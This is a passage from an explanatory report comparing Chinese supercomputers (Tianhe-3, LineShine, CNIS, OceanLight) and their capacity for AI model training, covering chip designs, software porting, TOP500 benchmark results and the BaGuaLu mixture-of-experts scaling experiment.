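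Its successor, the MT-3000, has a much more unusual design. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models*. Most of them work at the National University of Defense Technology, which developed the chip. Sixteen ordinary processor cores run Linux and manage the work. Four separate clusters do the arithmetic, each with 24 control cores. Every control core drives 16 accelerator cores, which all carry out the same instruction at the same time. In total, the chip has 1,536 accelerator cores and an FP64 peak of 11.6 teraflop/s.

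No operating system runs on the MT-3000's accelerator cores, so programs have to manage memory and threads there themselves. The accelerator cores are divided into four clusters. Each core can access only its own cluster's memory, and the ordinary cores have to handle any transfer between clusters, so programming the chip is more like programming four small accelerators than one large one.

Memory bandwidth is the chip's main weakness. Lu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers*, put the actual bandwidth at about 120 GB/s per chip, or 30 GB/s per cluster, against an FP16 peak of 32.4 teraflop/s. They calculated that a cluster needs 135 FP32 operations per byte to stay busy. Data blocks that just fill the cluster's two innermost kinds of memory provide about 15 operations per byte, so most of the arithmetic units would be idle.

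The remedy adds a stage in which the program first copies a block of the first matrix into a 6 MB memory shared by the whole cluster. In the FP32 version, this block has 720 by 2,048 numbers and nearly fills that memory. The program then copies smaller pieces of the block to the 64 KB memories of the control cores. At the same time, it broadcasts a piece of the second matrix to the 768 KB memories of all 24 groups of accelerator cores, so that one read from main memory serves the whole cluster. The accelerator cores multiply six rows at a time and keep the running totals nearby until they are complete. While they work, the program loads the next inputs and moves earlier results out.

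The MT-3000's compiler produced code that was too slow for the innermost step, so Lu and colleagues wrote that step by hand in assembly language. Their routines reached up to 70% of a cluster's peak FP16 performance. In the same study, ten MT-3000s generated text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model 67% to 84% faster than one Nvidia A800, which has about the same peak FP16 performance as the ten combined. However, the A800 ran DeepSpeed, and the team did not test faster GPU software such as vLLM. The experiment covered only inference, which needs far less memory than training.

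The published figures for Tianhe-3 are not quite consistent. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of steel in nuclear reactors, lists more than 110,000 nodes, each with one MT-3000 chip of up to 11.5 teraflop/s, and an FP64 peak of 1.6 exaflop/s. But 110,000 such chips reach only 1.27 exaflop/s, and 1.6 would take about 139,000. At 32.4 teraflop/s each in FP16, 110,000 chips have a peak of about 3.6 exaflop/s. The study also lists 32 GB of main memory per cluster, or 128 GB per chip, but programs can use rather less. Lu's team had about 20 GB per cluster.

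The biggest gap in the record concerns Tianhe Xingyi, at the Guangzhou center. Reliable figures for its processor, number of nodes and peak speed are missing, and it is unclear whether it uses the MT-3000. Any total for the Tianhe line therefore leaves out a machine that the center promoted for training large models.

### LineShine: matrix units inside a general-purpose processor

LineShine has no accelerators. Each node contains two LX2 processors. Each LX2 has 304 Arm cores on two dies (pieces of silicon), arranged in eight clusters of 38, and the cores in each cluster share a 28.5 MB cache. Cozma reports that each cluster physically has 40 cores, with two disabled, probably so that chips with a few faulty cores remain usable.

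The LX2 is much faster at training than a conventional server processor because every core also has a vector unit, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers, and a matrix unit. In FP64, the matrix unit takes eight numbers from each of two matrices, multiplies all 64 pairs and adds the products to a small block of running totals, for a total of 128 operations. If each of the 304 cores starts one such step in every clock cycle, at 1.55 GHz, the total is 60.3 teraflop/s, which matches the stated peak. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes training an image-compression model on the machine, reports a peak of 240 teraflop/s in BF16 and FP16, about four times the FP64 peak.

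The LX2 reaches its peak only when its matrix units are constantly busy. The rest of a training program, such as normalizing values or rearranging data, runs on the slower parts of the cores.

The LX2 has 32 GB of fast memory inside the chip package, with a total bandwidth of 4 TB/s, and 256 GB of ordinary DDR memory outside it. A cluster reads the fast memory more slowly the farther away it is. Zhang and colleagues measured 450 GB/s from a cluster's own 4 GB share, 230 GB/s from another cluster's share on the same die, 170 GB/s from the other die, and 45 GB/s from the other processor in the node. A cluster read the DDR memory attached to its own die at 125 GB/s. The clusters on a die share that DDR memory, so each presumably gets less when they all read at once.

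Most of what a training program needs will not fit in the fast memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of 2 billion parameters fills all 32 GB and leaves no room for intermediate results. The program has to keep the rest in DDR memory and copy it into fast memory when it is needed.

Zhang's team split matrix multiplication among the cores of a cluster. The cores jointly copy the second matrix into fast memory, rearranging it so that the matrix units can read it in order. Each core then copies its own part of the first matrix into a small private buffer and multiplies it by successive pieces of the shared matrix. The program uses blocks of 64 by 16 or 16 by 64, depending on which dimension of the result is longer, and sizes the pieces to fit the cluster's cache. When the matrices are too deep for one pass, it keeps partial sums in FP32 in the fast memory.

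*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes another approach, which uses a copying engine built into each die. The engine moves both input matrices from DDR into fast memory, the cores multiply them there, and the engine moves the result back. While the cores work on one layer of the model, the engine fetches the data for the next. For large transfers, the engine reached up to 1.4 times the bandwidth the cores achieved when copying the data themselves.

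Each LineShine node has eight 200 Gb/s network connections. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 381 GB/s between two nodes, counting both directions, out of a theoretical 400 GB/s. It also reports that the machine has 22,680 nodes, or 45,360 LX2 chips. At 60.3 teraflop/s per chip, the total matches the 2,736 petaflop/s on the TOP500 list, so the node count is probably right. That count implies a 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaflop/s. The two studies that trained models on LineShine earlier in 2026 had 20,480 nodes, with a 16-bit peak of 9.8 exaflop/s.

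### CNIS: a GPU cluster

CNIS is by far the closest of the four to a commercial AI cluster. It has 5,632 nodes, each with two 64-core server processors and eight GPU-type accelerators. Each accelerator has 64 GB of HBM2e, a type of stacked high-bandwidth memory, with a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s, and peaks at 32.7 teraflop/s in FP64, 65.5 in FP32 and 470 in FP16. In total, the machine has 45,056 accelerators and an FP16 peak of 21.2 exaflop/s. The paper describing CNIS does not identify the accelerators' maker or the machine's location.

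To multiply matrices on a GPU, a program starts thousands of threads, which the hardware runs in groups that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Each group computes one block of the result. It loads strips of the two matrices from main memory through an 8 MB cache and a small local memory into the registers, where the arithmetic takes place. Groups working on neighboring blocks use many of the same strips, which are often already in the cache. When one group is waiting for data, the hardware switches to another that is ready.

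This switching automates much of what programmers must plan by hand on the Sunway and Tianhe chips. GPU programmers who want top speed still tune block sizes and memory use, but CNIS provides tuned routines in a library, rocBLAS, which people training models can call through PyTorch without knowing how the blocks move.

The eight accelerators in a CNIS node exchange data over direct high-speed links, and each node has four 400 Gb/s connections to other nodes. A LineShine node has the same total bandwidth between nodes, but a CNIS node has nearly eight times the 16-bit peak. A program that averages gradients across the whole machine therefore has much less network bandwidth per unit of arithmetic on CNIS. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes two ways to ease the load on the network. One is to convert some of the data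 from FP32 to FP16 before sending it, and the other is to overlap the gradient exchange with parameter updates.

### The chips side by side

The table compares the four chips with two from Nvidia. For the A100, it uses the figures that Lu and colleagues list for the A800, a version for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic and memory speeds but slower links between GPUs.

| Chip | Machine and number of chips | Main memory per chip | Memory bandwidth per chip | 16-bit peak per chip | Operations needed per byte | 16-bit peak of machine |
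|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro | OceanLight, 102,400 | 96 GB | 0.31 TB/s | 55.3 teraflop/s | 180 | 5.7 exaflop/s |
| MT-3000 | Tianhe-3, about 110,000 | 128 GB | 0.12 TB/s | 32.4 teraflop/s | 270 | 3.6 exaflop/s |
| LX2 | LineShine, 40,960 | 32 GB fast, 256 GB slower | 4 TB/s (fast memory) | 240 teraflop/s | 60 | 9.8 exaflop/s |
| CNIS accelerator | CNIS, 45,056 | 64 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 470 teraflop/s | 261 | 21.2 exaflop/s |
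| Nvidia A100 | – | 80 GB | 1.9 TB/s | 312 teraflop/s | 161 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 teraflop/s | 295 | – |

The machines' ranking depends on the number format. In FP64, CNIS has a peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, and LineShine's is nearly twice that. In 16-bit formats, CNIS's peak is about twice LineShine's. The CNIS accelerator is more than 14 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, close to the H100's ratio, whereas the LX2 and the Sunway chip are only four times as fast. The CNIS accelerator was evidently designed with AI in mind, while the other three chips look like simulation processors with useful 16-bit units.

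The LX2 has the best operations-per-byte figure in the table, but that figure applies only to data in the fast memory. A cluster reading from DDR memory at 125 GB/s needs 240 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak of 30 teraflop/s, about as many as the CNIS accelerator. The MT-3000's figure of 270 is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because it uses the bandwidth that programs get in practice, while the other rows use theoretical bandwidth.

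Sunway's ratio of 180 is surprisingly lower than the H100's. The Sunway chip therefore needs less arithmetic per byte to run at full speed, so the common complaint that it has too little memory bandwidth for its arithmetic cannot fully explain its difficulties with AI. Memory capacity is not the obstacle either, since the chip has 96 GB, more than an H100.

Each Sunway chip is slow compared with an H100, so training work must be split among many more of them. One H100 has the 16-bit peak of about 18 Sunway chips. Those 18 chips have more total bandwidth than the H100, at 5.5 TB/s, but each has only its own 307 GB/s and needs its own share of the work. If a language model is trained with batches of 4 million tokens spread evenly over 102,400 Sunway chips, each chip gets 39 tokens. That is far below the roughly 180 that must share each fetch of the parameters for the chip to reach its peak.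 About 5,700 H100s have the same total peak, and each would get around 700 tokens.

The developer can instead split each layer of the model across a group of Sunway chips, so that every chip handles more tokens and fewer parameters. But the extra traffic between chips moves the problem from memory to the network, where the 16-to-3 oversubscription limits long-distance transfers. A bigger batch also helps, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each additional token.

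The chip is difficult to program because its local memory is fragmented. The 96 MB total is split into 384 separate pieces, which programs mostly have to fill and empty themselves. The cores work well on large, regular matrices, but language models also contain many smaller operations. For each of these, a programmer has to divide the data among the cores and decide what they exchange.

High power use is a particular drawback of LineShine. Cozma puts the LX2's power at 690 watts, close to the H100's 700-watt limit, but its peak 16-bit performance is only about a quarter of the H100's. Even at equal utilization, LX2 processors would use about four times as much electricity to train the same model.

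### Life without CUDA

Nvidia's advantage in software is harder to quantify. CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, includes a compiler and libraries for matrix multiplication, common neural-network operations and communication between GPUs. Nvidia and thousands of outside developers have improved these tools since 2007, and most AI research code is written to use them. None of the machines described here has Nvidia processors, so each needs a substitute for CUDA.

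PyTorch is portable in principle. When a program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch checks which device holds them and calls the version of the operation written for that device. To add a new processor, engineers have to supply those versions. PyTorch has roughly 2,000 operations, counting variants. Any one model uses a small fraction of them, but a center that serves many users needs most of the common ones. Training also requires a backward version of each operation to calculate gradients. An operation without a fast version may still run on an ordinary core, but it can delay the rest of the computation.

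Besides the individual operations, a port needs software that allocates device memory, because training programs constantly create and discard large arrays. It also needs queues, which CUDA calls streams, that let the processor calculate while data is moving. For runs on many chips, it needs a communication library that can quickly add up gradients from thousands of processors. Large-model developers also rely on packages that split a model across chips, and on custom routines that combine several operations to reduce memory traffic. Many of those routines are CUDA code and have to be rewritten.

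Engineers had to write even more basic software for the MT-3000. Fang and colleagues wrote a compiler, a math library and a thread-management system from scratch because no existing software would run on the accelerator cores. They also added support for OpenCL, an open standard for programming accelerators, which lets older scientific programs run on the chip. Most current large-model software does not use OpenCL. Lu's team later wrote about 10,000 lines of C++ and assembly for a system that runs Llama models but does not train them.

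Sunway programmers have had neural-network software for longer. Besides swCaffe, they have a library called swDNN, which Li and colleagues used in 2021 for a network that models quantum magnets. That network had 106,529 parameters, and even a small language model today has tens of thousands of times as many. AI researchers moved long ago from Caffe, the framework on which swCaffe is built, to PyTorch. Developers have to update a port as the original framework changes, and a center with a unique processor has few outside developers to share that work.

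LineShine has an easier start because PyTorch already runs on Arm processors, but speed is a problem. PyTorch's developers have focused mostly on GPUs, where each operation handles so much data that the time needed to launch it hardly matters. On the LX2, Zhang's team found that launching operations took about 24.2% of the running time. They reduced this to 1.9% by moving the launching to a separate thread, which prepares the next operations while the current one runs.

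PyTorch also has no CPU equivalent of CUDA streams. The materials researchers who trained on both LineShine and CNIS built one by dividing up the cores. Of the 38 cores in each cluster, 32 calculate, five handle only communication, and one runs the operating system. This works because 32 cores are enough to use all the memory bandwidth, but it leaves some of the matrix units idle.

CNIS has the smallest gap to close. Its software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, which PyTorch officially supports. The materials researchers could therefore use the standard PyTorch 2.7.1 release with compatible libraries for matrix multiplication and communication, but they still rewrote several operations that ran poorly on their irregular data. On an eighth of each machine, their tuning made training up to 2.9 times faster on CNIS and up to 5 times faster on LineShine. The smaller gain on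 CNIS is consistent with it having started closer to its potential, though some of the tuning was specific to one machine or the other.

CNIS is compatible with ROCm, but much research code includes CUDA routines written only for Nvidia chips, which developers often have to translate and retune for ROCm. They can use public tools to do this and draw on the experience of other users of AMD's software. A team that moves a model to the MT-3000 or the SW26010-Pro has to rely mostly on the center and a few university groups.

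## Benchmark results: what the machines score and what that says about AI

Peak speeds are calculated by multiplying chip specifications, while benchmark speeds are measured by a machine's owner, who runs a standard problem and reports the result. TOP500 publishes results for HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP. In all three, the computer solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b, for the unknown list x, given a square matrix A and a list b of known numbers. The benchmarks differ in the contents of A and the number format, so different parts of the machine limit the score.

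### How the benchmarks work

HPL fills the matrix A with random FP64 numbers and uses Gaussian elimination to factor it into two triangular matrices, after which finding x takes little work. For n equations, factoring takes about (2/3)n³ operations, nearly all of them in multiplications of large blocks. HPL therefore mainly tests a machine's FP64 arithmetic units. Nine of the ten fastest machines in June 2026 reached 64% to 82% of their peak on it.

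Owners usually choose the largest n that fits in memory, because larger problems keep the arithmetic units busier. Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan* lists the American machine's first HPL run at 6,306 seconds and 1.742 exaflop/s, or about 1.1 × 10^22 operations. That implies roughly 25 million equations and a 5.2-petabyte matrix, which would nearly fill the machine's 5.7 petabytes of fast memory. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about eight times as many operations, though at lower numerical precision.

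HPCG uses a sparse matrix, one that is mostly zeros, as in many grid simulations. The program starts with a guess for the solution and improves it in repeated rounds, each of which requires multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers. Each nonzero entry needs only two operations but takes up about 12 bytes in a common storage format, 8 for its value and 4 for its position. The program therefore does about one operation for every six bytes it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. LineShine's 45,360 processors can together read about 181 petabytes per second from fast memory, which would allow about 30 petaflop/s. Compared with that limit, the machine's score of 22 petaflop/s is quite good, even though it is less than 1% of peak.

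HPL-MxP is the closest of the benchmarks to AI training. As Dongarra describes it in *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*, the program makes a 16-bit copy of a dense n × n matrix A and factors the copy, which gives only an approximate solution x to Ax = b. It then calculates in FP64 how far Ax is from b, uses the 16-bit factors to estimate a correction, and repeats this until the answer is about as accurate as one computed entirely in FP64. Factoring takes on the order of n³ operations and each correction only about n², so almost all the arithmetic is in low precision. The score is (2/3)n³ divided by the total time, the same formula HPL uses, so the two scores are directly comparable.

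Even HPL-MxP is easier than training a model. Its matrix blocks are large and regular, and it rarely has to stop for the small operations that slow down a neural network. A run is also too short to show whether the machine can keep going through weeks of hardware failures. An HPL-MxP score is best read as an upper limit on the speed a training program could sustain.

### China's years off the list

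Tianhe-1A and TaihuLight, two of China's earlier TOP500 leaders, scored 2.57 and 93 petaflop/s on HPL. TaihuLight lost the lead in 2018, and no Chinese machine regained it for the next eight years.

China had faster machines in that period but did not submit them. Morgan reports a rumor that OceanLight was running by March 2021, and gives it an HPL score of 1.22 exaflop/s (his article has "petaflops", evidently a slip). That score is plausible, since it would be about 82% of the machine's FP64 peak. It would have put OceanLight far ahead of Japan's Fugaku, then the leader at 0.442 exaflop/s.

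Morgan's estimate for Tianhe-3, "maybe 1.57 exaflops" out of a peak of 2.05, is harder to accept. The study of reactor steel that used Tianhe-3 gives its peak as only 1.6 exaflop/s. Morgan's estimate would be 98% of that peak, and no large machine reaches 98% on HPL. He may be describing a different system, because he places the finished machine at the Guangzhou center in December 2023, the month that center unveiled Tianhe Xingyi.

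Chinese engineers clearly could have competed, because programs run on OceanLight and Tianhe-3 appeared in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. Their absence from the TOP500 is usually explained by US trade policy. Tom's Hardware says China stopped submitting its top systems around 2021, after the Entity List additions that hit Sugon and the Wuxi center. But Harold, in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, writes that China had submitted no HPL result since 2019. If he is right, the Wuxi center's listing in 2021 came too late to be the original cause.

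The best evidence comes from Dongarra, who was well placed to hear about a ban as a co-founder of the list. According to Tom's Hardware, he has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit, and that the aim was to avoid attention from Washington. But the researchers are unnamed, and no Chinese authority has published such an order. His account is fairly strong evidence of a ban, but weaker evidence of the reason for it.

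The explanations for China's return are mostly guesses. Tom's Hardware suggests that LineShine's all-Chinese design left Washington with no supplies to cut off, but OceanLight also used Chinese processors and its owners kept it off the list. The same article cites reports that LineShine's developers used no public money, which would make disclosure less politically risky, but this is hard to reconcile with the Shenzhen center's provincial and city backing. Addison Snell, head of the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters that the submission surprised him more than the speed did.

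LineShine kept first place in November 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same HPL score and core count as in June, so the second ranking almost certainly uses the original measurement. *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) reports that El Capitan's scores did not change either. China had 18 machines on the list and the United States had 163. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history.

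### LineShine's scores beside its rivals'

The table shows results from June 2026. The scores are from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and the power figures are from the main TOP500 list. For El Capitan, the gain from low precision is based on its current HPL score. The official table lists a gain of 9.6 because it uses the older score of 1.742.

| Machine | HPL, exaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP divided by HPL | Power, megawatts |
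|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 22.0 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.809 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 24.6 |
| Aurora, US | 1.012 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1.000 | – | 7.92 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 0.442 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 29.9 |
| CHIE-4, SoftBank, Japan | 0.135 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 24.4 | – |

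LineShine beat El Capitan by 22% on HPL and 26% on HPCG. The core count on the list matches the node count Feng and colleagues give, so the scores are for the whole machine. On HPL-MxP, LineShine came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's speed.

The LX2 explains most of this, because it is only four times as fast in 16-bit formats as in FP64. On HPL-MxP, LineShine reached 73% of its 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaflop/s, so its programmers had already used most of the hardware's capacity. El Capitan has 44,544 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 980 teraflop/s, for a total of 43.7 exaflop/s, and it reached less than 40% of that. Better software could in principle raise El Capitan's score far more than LineShine's.

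A machine with a large gain from low precision does much more AI work than its FP64 rank suggests. JUPITER Booster has less than half of LineShine's HPL score but nearly the same HPL-MxP score, at little more than a third of the power. For AI, the HPL-MxP score is more informative than the gain, because weak FP64 hardware also raises the gain. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 GPUs, gains a factor of 24 but has well under half of LineShine's low-precision speed.

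LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, 42% more than El Capitan. Its efficiency on HPL is modestly lower, at 52 gigaflop/s per watt compared with El Capitan's 61. If each machine draws about the same power on HPL-MxP as on HPL, LineShine achieves about 190 gigaflop/s per watt in low precision and El Capitan about 560. LineShine would then use about three times as much electricity for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic.

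### Why first place says little about AI capacity

HPL has become a poor measure of performance even in scientific computing. Dongarra, who has kept records of Linpack results since 1977, points out that computers' capacity for arithmetic was scarce when the benchmark began and is now plentiful. He writes that HPL scores no longer closely track the performance of real applications, and that designing a machine to score well can lead to the wrong choices.

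For AI the problem is worse, because chip designers are giving up FP64 speed to gain speed in smaller formats. Dongarra compares three generations of Nvidia GPUs:

| Nvidia GPU | FP64 peak, teraflop/s | 16-bit peak, teraflop/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

About 2,700 Rubin GPUs would match the 16-bit peak of LineShine, the machine in first place, but their combined FP64 peak would be only about 90 petaflop/s. That cluster would rank below CHIE-4, which was in 21st place in June with an HPL score of 135 petaflop/s.

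The list also leaves out most of the machines that companies use for AI. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. An HPL run takes a cluster away from paying work, and a cloud company gains little from telling its competitors how large its cluster is. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place at 0.561 exaflop/s, is the only machine from a cloud company in the top ten. But its listed peak implies about 12,600 H100s, with a combined 16-bit peak of about 12.5 exaflop/s, which is higher than LineShine's.

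CNIS has about twice LineShine's peak 16-bit performance and would probably rank around fifth on HPL, but it is not listed in the top ten. Harold concludes from LineShine's fourth place on HPL-MxP that US export controls have so far stopped China from building an AI supercomputer. He may be right about LineShine, but CNIS is a strong counterexample unless its accelerators turn out to be foreign.

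### Whether CPUs with matrix units can rival GPUs

LineShine's success has revived the old question of whether CPUs can compete with GPUs. *Do We Still Need GPUs?*, by Dongarra and fellow supercomputing researchers Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka, argues that CPUs with matrix units may rival GPUs for some work.

One reason to build matrix units into the CPU is to reduce the need to move data. In most AI servers, a CPU prepares the work and sends it to a GPU with its own memory. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists high transfer overhead, complex programming and idle hardware as drawbacks of this design. If the matrix units are inside the CPU, a program that alternates between simulation and a neural network can keep its data in one place. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, consider energy and data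 movement more important constraints than peak speed.

Another reason applies to running a finished language model. Matsuoka (2026) explains in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that a chip has to read the model's active parameters and its cached data on the earlier text from memory to generate each token. Speed therefore depends far more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The LX2's fast memory has slightly more bandwidth than an H100's, so the LX2 should generate text about as fast as an H100, provided developers can fit the model into 32 GB per processor or spread it efficiently over several.

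Matsuoka also counts LineShine among state-owned machines that do not have to recover their cost from customers. Such machines could run open models at prices commercial providers could not match. This would contribute to AI computing, but it would not help anyone train a large model.

Matsuoka was more doubtful about matrix units a few years ago. He co-authored *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2020), which examined whether scientific programs would benefit from them. The Next Platform reported that only nine of its 77 benchmarks multiplied dense matrices or used a library for dense linear algebra. Matsuoka commented that programs calculating physics directly would seldom need such operations, but also that programmers tend to adapt their applications to the hardware. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU*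 (2026) describes one such adaptation, a wave simulation tuned for the LX2's matrix units, which have about four times the theoretical peak of its vector units.

Critics respond mainly by citing LineShine's efficiency and low-precision results. Harold sums up the machine as "scale, not AI efficiency". The LX2's matrix units support 16-bit formats, so he goes too far in attributing the small gain on HPL-MxP to a lack of dedicated low-precision hardware. The gain is small partly because the matrix units also make FP64 unusually fast. His broader criticism still holds for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit and the LX2 is much slower than an H100.

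GPU users can also work around weak FP64 hardware with the Ozaki scheme, which Dongarra describes. A program splits each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices on fast low-precision units and adds up the products. Scientists could then do FP64 work on chips designed for AI, which would reduce the need for a CPU that is good at both. However, the version that uses 8-bit integers may not stay useful, because Nvidia has cut 8-bit integer speed from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 250 trillion on Rubin.

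In 2026, Intel and AMD published a joint specification for matrix operations on x86 processors. TechSpot reports that it is meant for smaller models and tasks that need quick responses. The companies do not intend it to replace GPUs in large-scale training.

For a center under US export controls, the CNIS accelerator may be a fairer comparison for the LX2 than Nvidia's chips. On paper, the CNIS accelerator is better for training, but the LX2's higher memory bandwidth may make it better for generating text with models that fit in its fast memory.

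## Training experiments on Sunway and Tianhe machines

A benchmark score only sets an upper limit on how fast a model could be trained, and training also requires software. The most ambitious attempt on a Sunway or Tianhe machine is BaGuaLu, a software system for training very large models. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He et al., 2022) describes running it on most of OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight.

### BaGuaLu on 96,000 nodes

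The team presented BaGuaLu, the biggest AI experiment on a state supercomputer, at a parallel programming conference in April 2022. Seventeen of the paper's 25 authors worked at Tsinghua University, and three of those also belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Five more came from Zhejiang Lab, another research institute, and three from the DAMO Academy, the research arm of Alibaba, which runs a large commercial cloud.

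None of the 25 gave a national supercomputing center as an affiliation, and OceanLight may not belong to one. The Japanese survey lists Wuxi as a guess for the machine's location, but Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, places it "(maybe)" in Qingdao, which is not among the ten cities with a national center.

BaGuaLu used about 96,000 nodes, each with one SW26010-Pro chip. Each chip has 390 cores, including the managing cores, for a total of 37.4 million. Lockwood lists three slightly different node counts for the whole machine, all near 107,000, so BaGuaLu used about 90% of it.

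The models were mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In each MoE layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for every token and picks one or a few to process it. The team tested three sizes, the smallest with eleven times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The table shows how much memory each would need at the usual 16 bytes per parameter if the machine stored one copy of each parameter.

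| Parameters | Memory for training state | Average per node |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 31 terabytes | 0.3 GB |
| 14.5 trillion | 232 terabytes | 2.4 GB |
| 174 trillion | 2.8 petabytes | 29 GB |

Memory is OceanLight's greatest strength. Its 96,000 nodes have 96 GB each, or 9.2 petabytes in total, as much as 115,000 H100s. That is enough to hold even the largest model, with room for intermediate results.

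BaGuaLu divides the work in two ways. Every token passes through the attention layers and the router, so each node keeps a copy of both, and the nodes process different text and average the resulting gradients. The experts hold nearly all the parameters, so the program spreads them across the machine. It sends each token to the node that holds its expert and then sends the result back. The backward pass repeats both trips for the gradients.

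These trips are inefficient on so many slow chips. A batch of 4 million tokens gives each node about 42. If the model represents a token as 4,096 16-bit numbers, each token takes up 8 kilobytes, and a node's 42 tokens may need to go to 42 different places. The network must deliver a huge number of tiny messages, and the fixed delay in sending each one can exceed the time its data spends on the link. Neighboring nodes can reduce the total delay by pooling their tokens and sending those bound for the same distant part of the machine together. Pooling matters more than usual on OceanLight because its long-distance links are oversubscribed.

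Routers also tend to send a disproportionate share of tokens to a few experts. If one expert receives four times the average number of tokens, the node that holds it takes about four times as long, and the others wait for it. The usual remedies are to penalize uneven routing during training or to cap the number of tokens an expert accepts and send the excess elsewhere. A cap keeps the machine busy, but some tokens then skip the layer or go to an expert that the router did not select. Speed tests do not measure whether this harms the finished model.

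The last problem is numerical precision. The Sunway chip handles FP16, FP32 and FP64, according to Tom's Hardware, which does not list BF16. In FP16, a parameter near 1 can change only in steps of about 0.001, so an adjustment of 0.0001 is lost to rounding. Training programs avoid this by applying the adjustments to an FP32 copy of the parameters. Gradients below about 6 × 10^-8 are also lost in FP16, so the program multiplies the error by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterward. If a value overflows, the program discards that step and lowers the factor. Parts of the model that are sensitive to rounding can stay in FP32, though this slows training somewhat.

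### One exaflop/s as a share of peak

Ma and colleagues report more than 1 exaflop/s in mixed precision for the model with 14.5 trillion parameters. For the largest model, they claim only that BaGuaLu "has the capability to train" it.

At 55.3 teraflop/s per chip, 96,000 chips have an FP16 peak of 5.3 exaflop/s, so the 14.5-trillion-parameter run reached about 19% of peak. Its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) may be a little lower, because such speeds sometimes include arithmetic repeated to save memory. A good run on Nvidia hardware reaches about 40%, on far fewer chips.

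For a first attempt at this scale, 19% is respectable. Reaching the same speed in FP32 would have required about three-quarters of the nodes' FP32 peak of about 1.3 exaflop/s, so the team evidently made substantial use of the chip's FP16 units.

### Parameter counts and the human brain

BaGuaLu became known for its parameter count rather than its speed. The paper calls its models "brain scale" in the title and compares 174 trillion parameters with the number of synapses in a human brain. Press reports in 2022 repeated the comparison and said the team had trained a model of that size. Some researchers later listed BaGuaLu beside GPT-3 in tables of large models, as though both were finished products.

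The comparison with synapses is weak, since estimates for the brain run up to 1,000 trillion and a parameter is just a number in a matrix. More importantly, the parameter count of an MoE model is a poor measure of how much training it received. If a developer doubles the number of experts and the router still picks one per token, the parameter count nearly doubles, but the extra experts mostly take up memory and add little arithmetic per token.

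In 2021, Alibaba researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters in ten days on 512 GPUs. The model had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Even at a generous 100 teraflop/s per GPU, the run would have used about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of what GPT-3 needed.

A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, would need much more computation. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) lists GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. A dense model with 174 trillion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would need 6 × (1.74 × 10^14) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about ten years at 1 exaflop/s.

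### Scaling demonstrations and finished models

BaGuaLu was a scaling demonstration, a test of whether a model fits on a machine and how fast each training step runs. Engineers can measure this in minutes or hours and then stop. Finishing a model means training it on all the training text and then testing how well it performs. The team did not train any of the three models to completion or compare their quality with that of other models.

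Papers about supercomputers outside China have been misread in the same way. When US researchers published a study on training a trillion-parameter model on Frontier, an American machine with AMD GPUs, many readers assumed that such a model now existed. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, explains that it was an engineering paper showing that a combination of existing software and methods worked up to that size. He still thought the result valuable because it confirmed that training software developed for Nvidia's GPUs also works on AMD's.

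BaGuaLu is valuable in a similar way, since it makes it possible to estimate what a full run would take. GPT-3 needed 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At 1 exaflop/s:

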